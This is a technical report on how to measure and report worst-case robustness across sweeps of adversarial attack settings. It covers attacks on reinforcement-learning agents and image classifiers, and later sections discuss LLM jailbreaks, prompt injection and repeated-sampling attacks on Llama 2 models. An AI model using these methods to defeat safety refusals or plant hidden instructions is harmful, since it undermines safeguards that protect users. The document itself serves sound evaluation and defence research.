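# Reporting worst-case robustness over a sweep of attack parameters

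## What a worst-case figure over an attack sweep measures

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system perform badly, usually by tampering with its input. Researchers measure a system's robustness, meaning how well it performs under attack, by attacking it and recording its scores. Nearly every attack has settings the attacker can choose, and a system that performs well under one setting may perform badly under another. Evaluators therefore run the attack at many settings and report the system's lowest score. This score is an estimate of how badly the system would do against the best attack the rules allow. Nobody can observe that worst case directly, and the estimate is based on a limited number of settings and trials.

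### Episodes, returns and threat models

Most of the clear cases come from reinforcement learning, a way of training software by reward. The trained program, or agent, repeatedly observes its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, or into probabilities over actions. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a game of Pong from the first serve to the last point, and the return is the total reward in that episode. (The formal definition in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) includes a discount factor, which shrinks rewards that arrive later, but the plain sum is enough for what follows.) A higher return is better for the agent, so the attacker wants it low.

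Many attacks on such agents change what the agent observes without changing its program. The attacker adds a small perturbation to the image before it reaches the agent, the agent picks a worse action than it otherwise would, and the game continues from the resulting state.

A score under attack means little unless the evaluator specifies a threat model, which states what the attacker may do. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines its threat model by the attacker's objective, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker aims to minimise the agent's expected return. A white-box attacker knows the agent's structure and parameters, while a black-box attacker does not and must train a substitute agent to practise on. The attacker can alter the agent's observations only by perturbations below a fixed size.

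That last limit is a budget, which for image classifiers is usually the size of the perturbation. For attacks on agents, the threat model can also set a second budget, the number of steps in an episode that the attacker can interfere with.

The attacker can set an attack parameter to any value, but the threat model fixes the budget. For example, projected gradient descent, a common attack on image classifiers, changes an image in many small steps and reduces the total change whenever it exceeds a limit. The step size is an attack parameter, and the limit is the budget. Trying twenty step sizes tests one threat model more thoroughly, whereas doubling the limit changes the threat model.

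In a sweep, the evaluator runs $K$ attack settings against the same system for $n$ episodes each. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, count each configuration of an attack as a separate attacker. By that count, a sweep of ten settings tests the system against ten attackers that differ in one number.

### The strategically-timed attack

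*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) introduced an attack designed to perturb only a few frames, at moments when the agent's action matters. Earlier work had perturbed every frame the agent saw. Lin and colleagues objected that this makes detection likely and wastes effort, since in Pong it hardly matters what the agent does while the ball is far from its paddle.

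They first wrote down the ideal version. Let an episode have $L$ steps, let $s_i$ be the observation at step $i$ and $\delta_i$ a perturbation, and let the switch $x_i$ equal 1 if the attacker strikes at step $i$ and 0 otherwise. The attacker solves

$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_L,\ \delta_1,\dots,\delta_L} \mathbb{E}[\text{return}] \quad \text{when the agent sees } s_i + x_i\delta_i \text{ and } \sum_{i=1}^{L} x_i \le \Gamma .$$

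The constant $\Gamma$ is the cap on attacked steps, and Lin and colleagues intend it to be far smaller than $L$. Nobody can solve this problem directly for an episode of realistic length. There are $2^L$ patterns of striking and not striking, and each strike changes the observations that come after it. So they replaced it with a rule of thumb that looks at one step at a time:

1. Compute a score for the current observation, the gap between the agent's most and least preferred actions: $c(s_i) = \max_a \pi(s_i,a) - \min_a \pi(s_i,a)$, where $\pi(s_i,a)$ is the probability the policy gives to action $a$.
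2. Compare the score with a threshold $\beta$. If $c(s_i)$ is below $\beta$, pass the observation on unchanged.
3. If $c(s_i)$ is at least $\beta$, strike. Search for a small perturbation that makes the agent prefer the action it originally liked least.
4. Let the game move on from whatever the agent does, and repeat.

The score is based on the idea that a well-trained agent strongly prefers some actions when a mistake would greatly reduce its reward, and is indifferent when its choice doesn't affect the reward. In Lin and colleagues' Pong example, a strike at frame 84, when the ball is close and the score is above the threshold, changes the agent's action from "up" to "down" and makes it miss. A strike at frame 25, when the ball is far away and the score is below the threshold, has no effect on the reward.

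Some agents, such as those trained with DQN, output an estimated value for each action rather than a probability. For these agents, Lin and colleagues convert the values into probabilities with the softmax function and then compute the same gap.

They ran the attack at several values of $\beta$ on agents playing five Atari games, and plotted the agent's reward against the share of steps attacked. On average, attacking about 25% of the steps did as much harm as attacking every step. They got the 25% figure from the sweep by taking the lowest attack rate at which the reward fell to the level of the every-step attack. They varied $\beta$ and let the number of attacked steps follow from it, rather than imposing $\Gamma$ as a hard limit.

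### Why nobody knows the best threshold in advance

With a hard cap on strikes, the attacker has to choose a threshold without knowing how quickly it will use them up. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps and the cap is 100 strikes. If 60% of observations score above a low threshold, spread evenly over the episode, the attacker runs out of strikes at about step 167 and has to leave the other 833 steps alone. If only 3% score above a high threshold, the attacker strikes about 30 times and ends the episode with 70 strikes unused (own calculation, with invented numbers). An intermediate threshold that 10% of observations exceed would make the strikes last exactly to the end. To find it, the attacker needs to know the distribution of scores in advance, but the strikes change that distribution by changing how the game unfolds.

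*Adversarial jamming attacks and defense strategies via adaptive deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes both failures in a different setting, where an attacker jams the radio channels that a learning agent tries to use. The attacker strikes when a score passes a threshold, stops after a fixed number of strikes per period, and resets the threshold at the end of each period using the scores just seen. In the simulations, the attacker reached the limit early and stopped when scores rose in the next period, and left some strikes unused when they fell.

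Lowering the threshold until the attacker always spends the whole budget may not do the most damage, because the score is only a proxy for the damage a strike will do. In the jamming experiments, a similar change made the attacker strike more often, and the victim's accuracy went up. This was partly because the victim in that setting keeps learning, and a steadier pattern of jamming is easier to learn. But the attacker was also making unnecessary strikes, which can happen in other settings too.

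The softmax gap also depends on the scale of the rewards. For an agent with two actions whose estimated values are 1.0 and 1.2, the gap is about 0.10 at the temperature of 1 that Lin and colleagues used. If every reward in the game is multiplied by ten, the values become 10 and 12 and the gap rises to about 0.76 (own calculation). The agent's relative preference is the same, but a threshold of 0.5 now triggers a strike. A threshold that worked well against one agent therefore may not suit another. Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, criticize attacks of this type for depending on a threshold "decided manually", and they train a second agent to choose the moments instead.

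An evaluator in a simulator can replay the task at many thresholds and see which does the most damage. A real attacker may not be able to do this. In *Online Adversarial Attacks*, Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues (2021) study attackers who see each input once and must decide immediately whether to use one of a few permitted attempts on it. They point out that the method of Lin and colleagues needs several passes through the data.

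### The quantities behind the reported number

From here on $t$ stands for the attack threshold (the $\beta$ of Lin and colleagues) and $b$ for the budget (their $\Gamma$, or any other limit in the threat model). Define

$$J(t,b) = \text{the true mean return of the agent when the attacker uses threshold } t \text{ under budget } b .$$

"True mean" refers to the average over endlessly many episodes, with all the randomness of the starting position, the environment, the agent's own choices and the attack. The agent stays fixed throughout. Nobody knows $J(t,b)$, but anyone can estimate it by running $n$ episodes and averaging the returns $G_1,\dots,G_n$:

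$$\hat J(t,b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} G_j(t,b).$$

Now let the sweep contain thresholds $t_1,\dots,t_K$. Three different minima come into play, and confusion between them accounts for much of the trouble with worst-case figures:

$$\hat m_K(b) = \min_{k} \hat J(t_k,b), \qquad m_K(b) = \min_{k} J(t_k,b), \qquad m^*(b) = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}(b)} J(a).$$

The evaluator computes the sweep minimum $\hat m_K(b)$, the lowest of the observed averages. The true minimum over the tested thresholds, $m_K(b)$, is what the evaluator would get from the same $K$ thresholds with unlimited episodes. The true minimum over all attacks that the threat model permits, $m^*(b)$, is the lowest true mean return $J(a)$ under any attack $a$ in the set $\mathcal{A}(b)$ of permitted attacks. This set includes attacks at thresholds between the tested ones, and attacks that use a different score, a better method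 of finding perturbations, or no threshold at all. Strictly speaking, a claim of worst-case robustness is a claim about $m^*(b)$.

The distance between what evaluators report and what they would like to know splits into two parts:

$$\hat m_K(b) - m^*(b) = \underbrace{\big[\hat m_K(b) - m_K(b)\big]}_{\text{error from noisy averages}} + \underbrace{\big[m_K(b) - m^*(b)\big]}_{\text{search gap}} .$$

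The search gap cannot be negative if every tested attack is permitted, because the minimum over all permitted attacks cannot be higher than the minimum over the tested ones. The error from noise can be positive or negative in a particular experiment, but it is negative or zero on average. Suppose the strongest permitted attack would reduce an agent's mean return to 50, the best threshold in the sweep reduces it to 58, and noise brings the lowest observed average down to 54 (invented numbers). The reported 54 is below the true minimum for the sweep but above the true minimum for the threat model. Running more episodes would move the reported figure towards 58 and further from 50, which is the figure that matters to the defender.

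### Why evaluators report the strongest attack

The attacker chooses the attack's settings. If an agent averages 90 over nine thresholds and scores 20 at the tenth, an attacker who finds the tenth will use it every time. The overall average of 83 is the expected score against an attacker who picks thresholds at random. Averages can also rank agents misleadingly. Andam and colleagues ran five agents against 432 configurations of one attack, and both the mean and the median over configurations put an agent with catastrophic failures in first place, ahead of an agent that had none.

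The worst-case figure also depends on which types of attack are tested. On a simulated two-legged walking task, one of the defended agents that Andam and colleagues tested scored about 5,781 without an attack. The strongest of 600 attackers of one type reduced its score to 4,701, a loss of 19%. The strongest of 432 attackers of another type reduced it to 1,624, a loss of 72% (percentages calculated for this report). The standard deviations are large, at 1,779 and 1,286, but the difference between the attacks is larger than either. An evaluator who had only the first type of attack could have run hundreds of configurations and still concluded that the defence mostly worked.

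By 2020, image classification researchers had learned to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence being tested. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had gone through some adaptive testing, and circumvented every one with existing techniques. In many cases, the original testers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so their result doesn't estimate how often defences fail in general, but it is strong evidence that competent people trying to attack their own system can stop too early. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, so the lowest result from sweeping the settings of one attack may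 not be the true worst case.

Defences for language models have since repeated the pattern. These systems face jailbreaks, in which a user talks the model out of its restrictions, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in the material the model reads. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tuned and scaled up several general attack methods against twelve recent defences. Most of the twelve had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. (A success rate runs the opposite way from a return. Higher is worse for the defender, so the worst case is the highest rate in the sweep.)

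*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) gives a more recent comparison, reporting the strongest fixed attack and the strongest adaptive attack for each defence. For defences with low attack success rates under fixed attacks, the rates rose to as much as 50% under adaptive attacks. However, the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 that the paper describes as vulnerable, so part of the increase may come from the harder cases rather than the better attack.

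### Too high, too low, and "optimistic"

The reported figure can be wrong in three ways. If the sweep skipped the damaging thresholds or left out a stronger kind of attack, the figure is too high and the system looks more robust than it is. If the evaluator picked the lowest of several noisy averages, the figure tends to be too low, since that average probably reflects some bad luck for the agent as well as the attack's real strength. The figure is also too low if the evaluator let the setting vary with information the attacker would not have, for instance by taking the lowest score separately on each episode after seeing how it turned out. A single experiment can contain all three errors, and readers cannot tell from the reported figure alone which is largest.

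This is why the word "optimistic" causes misunderstandings. A reader thinking of the defender will take an optimistic estimate of robustness to be too high, while a reader thinking of the attacker may take it to credit the attacker with too much, which makes the agent's score too low. Published work uses both senses. *Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses the second when it describes the assumption of full access to the agent's network as "too optimistic from an attacker's perspective". An evaluation built on that assumption would, if anything, be pessimistic about the defence. It is safer to say that a figure is too high or too low, or to name the side it favours.

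### A running example

Suppose an evaluator tests one trained agent at one fixed budget, sweeping $K = 10$ thresholds and running $n = 50$ episodes at each. All 500 episodes are independent, and the return of a single episode has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 20$ at every threshold.

Each of the ten averages then has a standard error, its typical distance from the true mean, of $20/\sqrt{50} \approx 2.8$ points. Andam and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes for each attack, which would reduce the standard error to about 0.6 points if the standard deviation were the same (both standard errors are own calculations). With 50 episodes, two thresholds whose averages differ by 3 points may well be equally damaging, and the evaluator will report the lowest of the ten averages.

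## Choosing which minimum to report

The running example has one agent and one budget, so there is only one way to take the lowest average. Most evaluations cover several budgets, or several test conditions such as game levels or amounts of sensor noise. The evaluator can then average over the conditions and then take the minimum, take the minimum in each condition and average those minimums, or take the minimum within each episode. These procedures give different numbers for the same data, and the right choice depends on what the attacker knows when it picks a setting.

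### Three minima and their order

Suppose a share $w_c$ of episodes takes place under condition $c$, with the shares adding up to 1. Let $G(t_k,c)$ be the return of one episode at threshold $t_k$ under condition $c$, and let $J(t_k,c)$ be its true mean. The three quantities are

$$V_{\text{committed}} = \min_k \sum_c w_c\, J(t_k,c),$$

$$V_{\text{pointwise}} = \sum_c w_c \min_k J(t_k,c),$$

$$V_{\text{episode}} = \sum_c w_c\, \mathbb{E}\big[\min_k G(t_k,c)\big].$$

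$V_{\text{committed}}$ is the lowest mean return under any single setting kept throughout. It is the right figure for a committed attacker, who must fix the setting before learning which condition applies.

$V_{\text{pointwise}}$ is the average of the pointwise minimum. It corresponds to an attacker who knows the condition and has had time to retune for it, but can't predict how the coming episode will turn out.

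$V_{\text{episode}}$ is the per-episode minimum. To achieve it, an attacker would have to rewind the same episode to try each setting, then keep the most damaging run.

Each quantity is at most the one before it, and the proof takes two lines:

1. In every condition $\min_j J(t_j,c) \le J(t_k,c)$ for each $k$. Averaging over conditions and then choosing the best $k$ gives $V_{\text{pointwise}} \le V_{\text{committed}}$.
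2. In every episode $\min_j G(t_j,c) \le G(t_k,c)$ for each $k$, so $\mathbb{E}[\min_j G(t_j,c)] \le \min_k J(t_k,c)$. Averaging over conditions gives $V_{\text{episode}} \le V_{\text{pointwise}}$.

The committed and pointwise figures are equal when one setting is the most damaging in every condition. With a single condition, both always equal $m_K(b)$, the true minimum over the tested thresholds. The pointwise and per-episode figures are equal only if, within each condition, one setting gives the lowest return in every episode, which hardly ever happens when outcomes are random.

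All three minimums are true values, but an evaluator has only estimates of them. Noise in the averages makes the committed and pointwise estimates too low on average. The per-episode estimate is an ordinary average over episodes, so it doesn't have this bias, but for most attackers it estimates the wrong quantity.

### Two conditions and three thresholds

Take three thresholds and two equally common conditions, with these true mean returns (invented numbers):

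| Threshold | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 28 | 38 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 35 | 37.5 |
| Lowest in each column | 40 | 20 | 30 |

The best single threshold is 0.8, with an average of 37.5, while the pointwise minimum averages 30. The table doesn't determine which of these averages to publish.

Suppose the columns are caps of 50 and 300 on the number of strikes. As before, a low threshold uses up a small cap too early, and a high threshold leaves much of a large cap unused. An attacker knows its own cap, so it will use a threshold of 0.8 with the small cap and 0.2 with the large one. The pointwise minimum is then correct, and 37.5 would overstate the agent's robustness. But the evaluator should publish the pair 40 and 20 as well as their average, because each attacker has only one cap and the average depends on which caps the evaluator tested.

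Now suppose the columns are conditions that the attacker cannot observe, such as whether the operator has turned on a filter that cleans up the camera image. The attacker has to choose one threshold for both conditions, and the lowest average it can reach is 37.5. To reach 30, it would have to use 0.8 when the filter is off and 0.2 when it is on, which it can't do without knowing the filter's state. Choosing thresholds at random doesn't help, since any mixture gives a weighted average of 40, 38 and 37.5.

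The committed figure also depends on how common each condition is. If condition 1 made up 45% of episodes rather than half, the three averages would be 38, 37 and 37.25, and the attacker's best single threshold would be 0.5 (own calculation), which isn't the most damaging in either column. An evaluator who keeps only the most damaging run in each column can therefore lose the setting a committed attacker would choose.

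Many real attackers have partial information about the condition. Suppose the attacker gets a signal that is right 80% of the time in either condition. It does best with a threshold of 0.8 when the signal points to condition 1 and 0.2 when it points to condition 2. The agent's mean return is then $0.8 \times 40 + 0.2 \times 60 = 44$ in condition 1 and $0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 35 = 23$ in condition 2, for an average of 33.5. An attacker might also work out the condition during the episode and change its threshold partway through. This is a new attack with its own switching rule, which the evaluator should build and run. The pointwise minimum only roughly estimates the result, because the attacker spends part of the episode working out the condition.

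When the columns are budgets, a curve is the natural thing to publish. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, recombined the parts of well-known attacks on classifiers into 576 attacks and plotted the model's accuracy against the budget each attack had consumed. They then took the lower envelope, the pointwise minimum of the curves (the lowest accuracy at each budget), and ranked attacks by the area between each attack's curve and the envelope, with smaller areas ranking higher. An attacker who knows its budget can reach any point on the envelope by choosing the right attack.

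Reporting a curve also keeps the comparison from depending on one choice of budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, compared 20 defended classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Under one common measure of perturbation size, 17 of the 20 moved at least five places in the ranking when the perturbation budget was changed from the main leaderboard's value. The curves for some pairs of defences cross, so one leads at the usual budget and the other leads at larger budgets. Reporting a single budget, or an average over budgets, hides the crossing.

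### Retrying the same episode

Suppose two attack settings each make an agent fail in 30% of episodes, and failures under one are independent of failures under the other. An attacker who has to choose one setting cannot push the agent's success rate below 70%. The per-episode minimum counts an episode as a success only if the agent succeeds under both settings, which happens in $0.7 \times 0.7 = 49\%$ of episodes. With ten such settings, the figure is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%.

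If the evaluator runs one setting twice with fresh randomness and scores each episode by the worse run, the result is again 49%, so the whole 21-point drop comes from the second try rather than from tuning.

Numerical returns behave in the same way. Suppose that in the running example, which has ten thresholds and a per-episode standard deviation of 20, every threshold has a true mean of 60 and returns are normally distributed. The lowest of ten independent draws is on average about 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the per-episode minimum averages about 29 (own calculation). The reported return is then about half the true mean, even though there is nothing to gain from choosing among these thresholds. Running more episodes would only make the estimate of 29 more precise.

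The 49% also assumes that the failures are independent. If both settings broke the agent in exactly the same episodes, the per-episode minimum would be 70%, and if they never broke it in the same episode, it would be 40%. The two failure rates alone therefore don't determine the per-episode minimum. An evaluator who starts each run from a fresh random seed has no meaningful way to pair the episodes, because episode 17 under one threshold has only its number in common with episode 17 under another.

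The per-episode minimum is cautious, but it can put two defences in the wrong order. Suppose agent A is the one above, and agent B has a fixed weakness that makes it fail in the same 40% of episodes under either setting. Against an attacker who gets one attempt, A succeeds 70% of the time and B 60%. The per-episode minimum is 49% for A and 60% for B, so a buyer who relied on it would pick B, even though B fails more often against that attacker.

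Some attackers can in fact rewind. If the game and the policy are both deterministic and the attacker has a copy of each, it can rehearse every setting offline and then use the one that did the most damage. The per-episode minimum is right for that attacker. A more common case is an attacker who sees the starting position $x$ but can't foresee the randomness that follows. It can choose a setting to suit the position, and the matching quantity is

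$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_k \mathbb{E}\big[G(t_k)\mid x\big]\Big],$$

a pointwise minimum with the starting position as the condition. To estimate it, the evaluator has to run each setting several times from each starting position and average those runs before taking the minimum. With one run per position and setting, the estimate turns back into the per-episode minimum.

### Why image classifiers get a minimum for each image

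Most image classifiers are deterministic, so the same image always gets the same answer. An attacker who also has a copy of the model can try every attack on each image and know which ones will succeed before sending anything, so the per-example minimum is the correct figure.

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, argued for attack bundling when adding it to CleverHans, a software library of attacks. The evaluator runs all the attacks on each image, counts the image as broken if any of them works, and only then averages over images. Papers at the time often listed the error rate under each of several attacks and took the highest. Goodfellow objected that this rate can be far below the true worst case. Suppose a test set has two images, one attack fools the model only on the first, and another fools it only on the second. Each attack has an error rate of 50%, but an attacker who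 picks the right attack for each image always succeeds. With $n$ images and $n$ attacks that each work on a different image, the highest single-attack error rate is $1/n$, while the true worst case is 100%.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, makes the same recommendation and adds a practical reason. Separate figures for each attack can show only that defence A is stronger against attack X and defence B against attack Y, which doesn't help anyone choose between them. Taking the most effective attack on each image gives each defence a single score, and the scores can be compared if both defences face the same threat model. The guide also says that, in practice, the single most effective attack overall often comes very close to the per-example result.

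AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, follows this principle, and its results support that concession. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined two versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the model, and a random search that needs no access to the model's internals. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. By my count, for 41 of the 46 deterministic models in their main results, accuracy under the strongest single attack was within one percentage point of accuracy under all four. The largest difference was about 2 points, with 29.1% of images correctly classified under the strongest single attack and 26.9% under all four.

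A per-example minimum covers only the attacks in the pool, so it doesn't remove the search gap. One model in Croce and Hein's results had a reported accuracy under attack of 52.4%, which the random search alone lowered to 20.4% and the full set of attacks to 18.5%. *RobustBench*, the leaderboard that grew out of this work, reports that running the random search on the same model with 30 random starts instead of one lowered accuracy to 7.4%. The extra starts are legitimate because the classifier is deterministic, so any perturbation that fools it once will fool it again.

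The attack frontier that Scionis and colleagues use in their 2026 evaluation extends the idea to every budget at once. Each attack $a$ in their pool searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify image $x$, and returns its size, $d_a(x)$. The frontier keeps the smallest size any attack found:

$$d_{a^*}(x) = \min_{a} d_a(x).$$

At budget $\varepsilon$, the model's accuracy is the share of images with $d_{a^*}(x) > \varepsilon$, so one pass over the images yields the whole curve. This curve assumes an attacker who tunes the attack to both the image and the budget. Running the entire pool takes a lot of compute, but Scionis and colleagues show that a well-chosen subset, limited to 12,000 passes through the model per image, comes very close to the full pool's result. They score a subset by the share of the frontier's reduction in area under the accuracy curve that it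 achieves. The chosen subset scored above 98% on each of 13 models that weren't used to select it. These scores measure closeness to the best attacks in the pool, and a stronger attack from outside the pool would lower the frontier itself.

Per-example minima understate the accuracy of a randomized classifier. A model that gives a wrong answer at random 10% of the time, whatever the image, has 90% accuracy with or without an attack that does nothing. If four such attacks are run and one success is enough to count an image as misclassified, the reported accuracy would be $0.9^4$, or about 66% (own calculation). RobustBench avoids this problem by accepting only models whose output is fully deterministic. It runs its attacks in sequence, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones, so a single random error would permanently remove an image. Croce and colleagues point out that accuracy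 under attack is itself defined differently for randomized models.

Croce and Hein changed the rule to test six randomized models, three of them at two budgets. They ran each attack five times and, for each image, took the attack that did better on average. This is the pointwise minimum with the image as the condition, and it suits an attacker who can choose an attack for each image but can't control the model's randomness. For three of the six models, the result was more than 3 points below the best single attack's, a larger difference than for any deterministic model. Some of that difference is probably due to chance, since five runs are too few to tell which of two similar attacks is better on a given image.

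Goodfellow noticed the same problem and proposed a similar fix, averaging each candidate over several calls to the model before choosing. He also listed attackers whose abilities bundling overstates even if the model is deterministic. An attacker with a perfect copy of the model may not know the input in advance and may have too little time to try many attacks once it arrives. An attacker without a copy has to experiment on the live system, where the operator may ban an account that appears to be testing many attacks. Both are committed attackers, or close to it, so the appropriate figure for them is the one for a single attack used throughout.

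### Success within k attempts

Language models usually draw each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. Evaluators often give the attacker several attempts at each goal, such as obtaining instructions for a phishing site, and count the goal as achieved if any attempt works. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

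$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Since a higher success rate is worse for the defender, this is the per-episode minimum turned upside down, with attempts in place of settings.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates mix up these quantities. Their main example is a study that compared two ways of jailbreaking a model from Meta's Llama 2 family. One method, GCG, searches for a string of characters to add to the harmful request. The other, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The reported success rates were 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation. But GCG got one response per request, while Generation Exploitation got 392 (eight at each of 49 settings), from which a scoring program picked the most promising.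 A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show which method is better.

They then separated the effect of the settings from the effect of repeated attempts. Using the same 100 harmful requests and two Llama 2 models, they drew 49 responses to each request at each of the 49 settings. The success rate of a single attempt stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, where the model picks its words most randomly. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily as the settings became more random.

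This can happen because the average success rate doesn't show how successes are spread across requests. Suppose a model always complies with 20 requests out of 100 and never with the other 80. Its success rate is 20% whether each request is tried once or ten times. A second model has a 20% chance of complying with each request on every attempt, so its success rate is 20% for one attempt but 89% for ten (own calculation). Chouldechova and colleagues found that more random settings moved the models from something like the first pattern towards the second. Many requests that had almost never worked began to work occasionally, while others became less reliable.

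It follows that nobody can convert an average one-attempt rate into a rate for ten attempts. The evaluator needs the number of successes on each request. If $s$ out of $n$ recorded attempts on a request succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $k$ of them contains at least one success is

$$1-\binom{n-s}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With one success in 50 attempts and $k = 10$, this is 20%. Averaging it over requests gives an estimate for any $k$ up to 50 from the same recordings, so an evaluator can report the rates for 1, 10 and 50 attempts without running more attempts.

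A sophisticated attack should also have to beat repeated attempts with the plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks and repeated each one 50 times, unchanged, to a Llama 2 model at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original comparison had reached 88% on that model, and many had stayed below 60%. The two experiments used different programs to judge whether a response was harmful, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Even so, much of the apparent strength of sophisticated attacks may have come from the number of tries.

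The judge's errors also add up over attempts, so a judge that is accurate enough for one attempt may be useless for several hundred. Suppose the model always refuses, but the judge independently has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each refusal. After 392 attempts at each request, the judge will have flagged at least one response to 98% of the requests (own calculation), and the evaluator will report that the model has almost no defences.

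Names are no guide to which quantity a paper reports. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, some authors use "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one attack worked, and others use it for the success rate of the single best attack over all goals. For $K$ attacks $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_K$ and a randomly chosen goal $P$, these are

$$\Pr\big[\text{some } \tau_k \text{ succeeds on } P\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \max_k \Pr\big[\tau_k \text{ succeeds on } P\big].$$

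The probability on the left is for an attacker who can try everything on each goal, and the one on the right is for a committed attacker. The left one is always at least as large, for the same reason that the per-episode minimum is below the others.

For a user trying to get forbidden information out of a chatbot, success within $k$ attempts is usually the right measure. The user can ask again, read every answer and keep the useful one, and loses little from earlier refusals. Prompt injection is often different, because someone who hides an instruction in a web page may get only one chance with each agent that visits and may never find out whether it worked. If the attacker can plant a hundred pages or send a hundred emails, $k = 100$ is reasonable. The threat model should include $k$ along with the rest of the attacker's budget, because a success rate is hard to interpret without it.

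### Averaging over the worst attackers

A minimum rests on a single setting, and some evaluators find that too severe. If one configuration in several hundred breaks an agent and the rest barely affect it, a report that gives only the minimum makes the agent look the same as one that nearly every configuration breaks. The mean over configurations has the opposite fault, as the earlier example from Andam and colleagues showed: both the mean and the median ranked an agent with catastrophic failures first among five. CVaR over attackers lies in between. Arrange the $K$ mean returns from lowest to highest, $J_{(1)} \le \dots \le J_{(K)}$, and choose a fraction $\alpha$ such that $\alpha K$ is a whole number. Then

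$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha K}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha K} J_{(i)}.$$

With $\alpha = 1/K$ this is the minimum, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is the mean over all settings.

A simplified version of the five-agent example, with invented numbers, shows why the lower end matters. Agent A scores 5,000 against 95% of attackers and 0 against the other 5%. Agent B scores 4,000 against all of them. A has the higher mean (4,750) and the higher median (5,000). A's CVaR is 0 at $\alpha = 0.05$, 2,500 at $\alpha = 0.10$, and 4,500 at $\alpha = 0.50$, while B's is 4,000 at every $\alpha$. B therefore has the higher CVaR when $\alpha$ is below 0.25, and A does when it is above.

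Such a reversal occurs in the real results of Andam and colleagues. On Walker2d, the two-legged walking task, they compared their own training method, Advis, with an older one, SA-Reg, which penalises the agent during training for changing its behaviour when its observation changes slightly. Advis has the higher CVaR for fractions up to 2%, and SA-Reg does from there up to 10%, the largest fraction they plot. The minimum is much higher for Advis, at about 2,155 against 401. With no attack, SA-Reg scores higher, at 6,129 against 4,627. On the other two tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, Advis leads at every fraction from 1% to 10%, so the choice makes no difference there.

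Andam and colleagues recommend a small fraction where rare failures are unacceptable and a larger one where performance against a broad range of attacks also matters. This is sensible, but the evaluator's choice of fraction can decide which method wins. On Walker2d, the strictest fractions favour their own method, and the ranking reverses at larger ones. They plotted the whole range, so readers can see the reversal. An evaluator who intends to report only one fraction should choose it before looking at any results.

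Readers should also check how each attacker's score is averaged over episodes. Andam and colleagues use the interquartile mean over 1,000 episodes, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the returns and averages the rest. Suppose an attack makes an agent score 0 in 20% of episodes and 5,000 in the others. The ordinary mean is 4,000, but the interquartile mean is 5,000, as if the attack had done nothing (own calculation). The score for the worst attacker can therefore still leave out the worst episodes. Some work instead applies CVaR to the episodes, averaging the worst few percent of runs under one attack. This differs from CVaR over attackers, which averages the scores under the most damaging attackers.

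The main weakness of CVaR over attackers is that it depends on which settings are in the grid. Suppose an evaluator tests ten settings and gets a mean return of 20 on one, 60 on another and 90 on the other eight. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the CVaR is the average of the two lowest returns, 40. Adding ten harmless settings that also return 90 raises it to 65, because the worst fifth now includes two returns of 90. Adding ten settings close to the most damaging one, each with a return of 20, lowers the CVaR to 20. The agent is the same in all three cases, and the minimum is always 20. An evaluator could bring the CVaR close to 90 by adding enough harmless settings, but adding settings can never raise the minimum.

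CVaR gives every setting in the grid equal weight, as if attackers drew their settings at random from the evaluator's list. No attacker does this, although one with little time to tune might come close. We can describe such an attacker more directly by stating how many settings it can try. In the invented example of agent A, 5% of settings are devastating, and an attacker who tries 14 at random and keeps the best has a 51% chance of finding a devastating one (own calculation). This figure also depends on the grid, but a threat model can at least specify the number of tries, and a reader can judge whether 14 is realistic.

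## Building a sweep strong enough to test the defence

Running more episodes makes every average in a sweep more accurate, but only a better set of attacks can close the search gap.

### Every tested attack gives an upper bound

For any attack $a$ that the threat model permits,

$$m^*(b) \le J(a),$$

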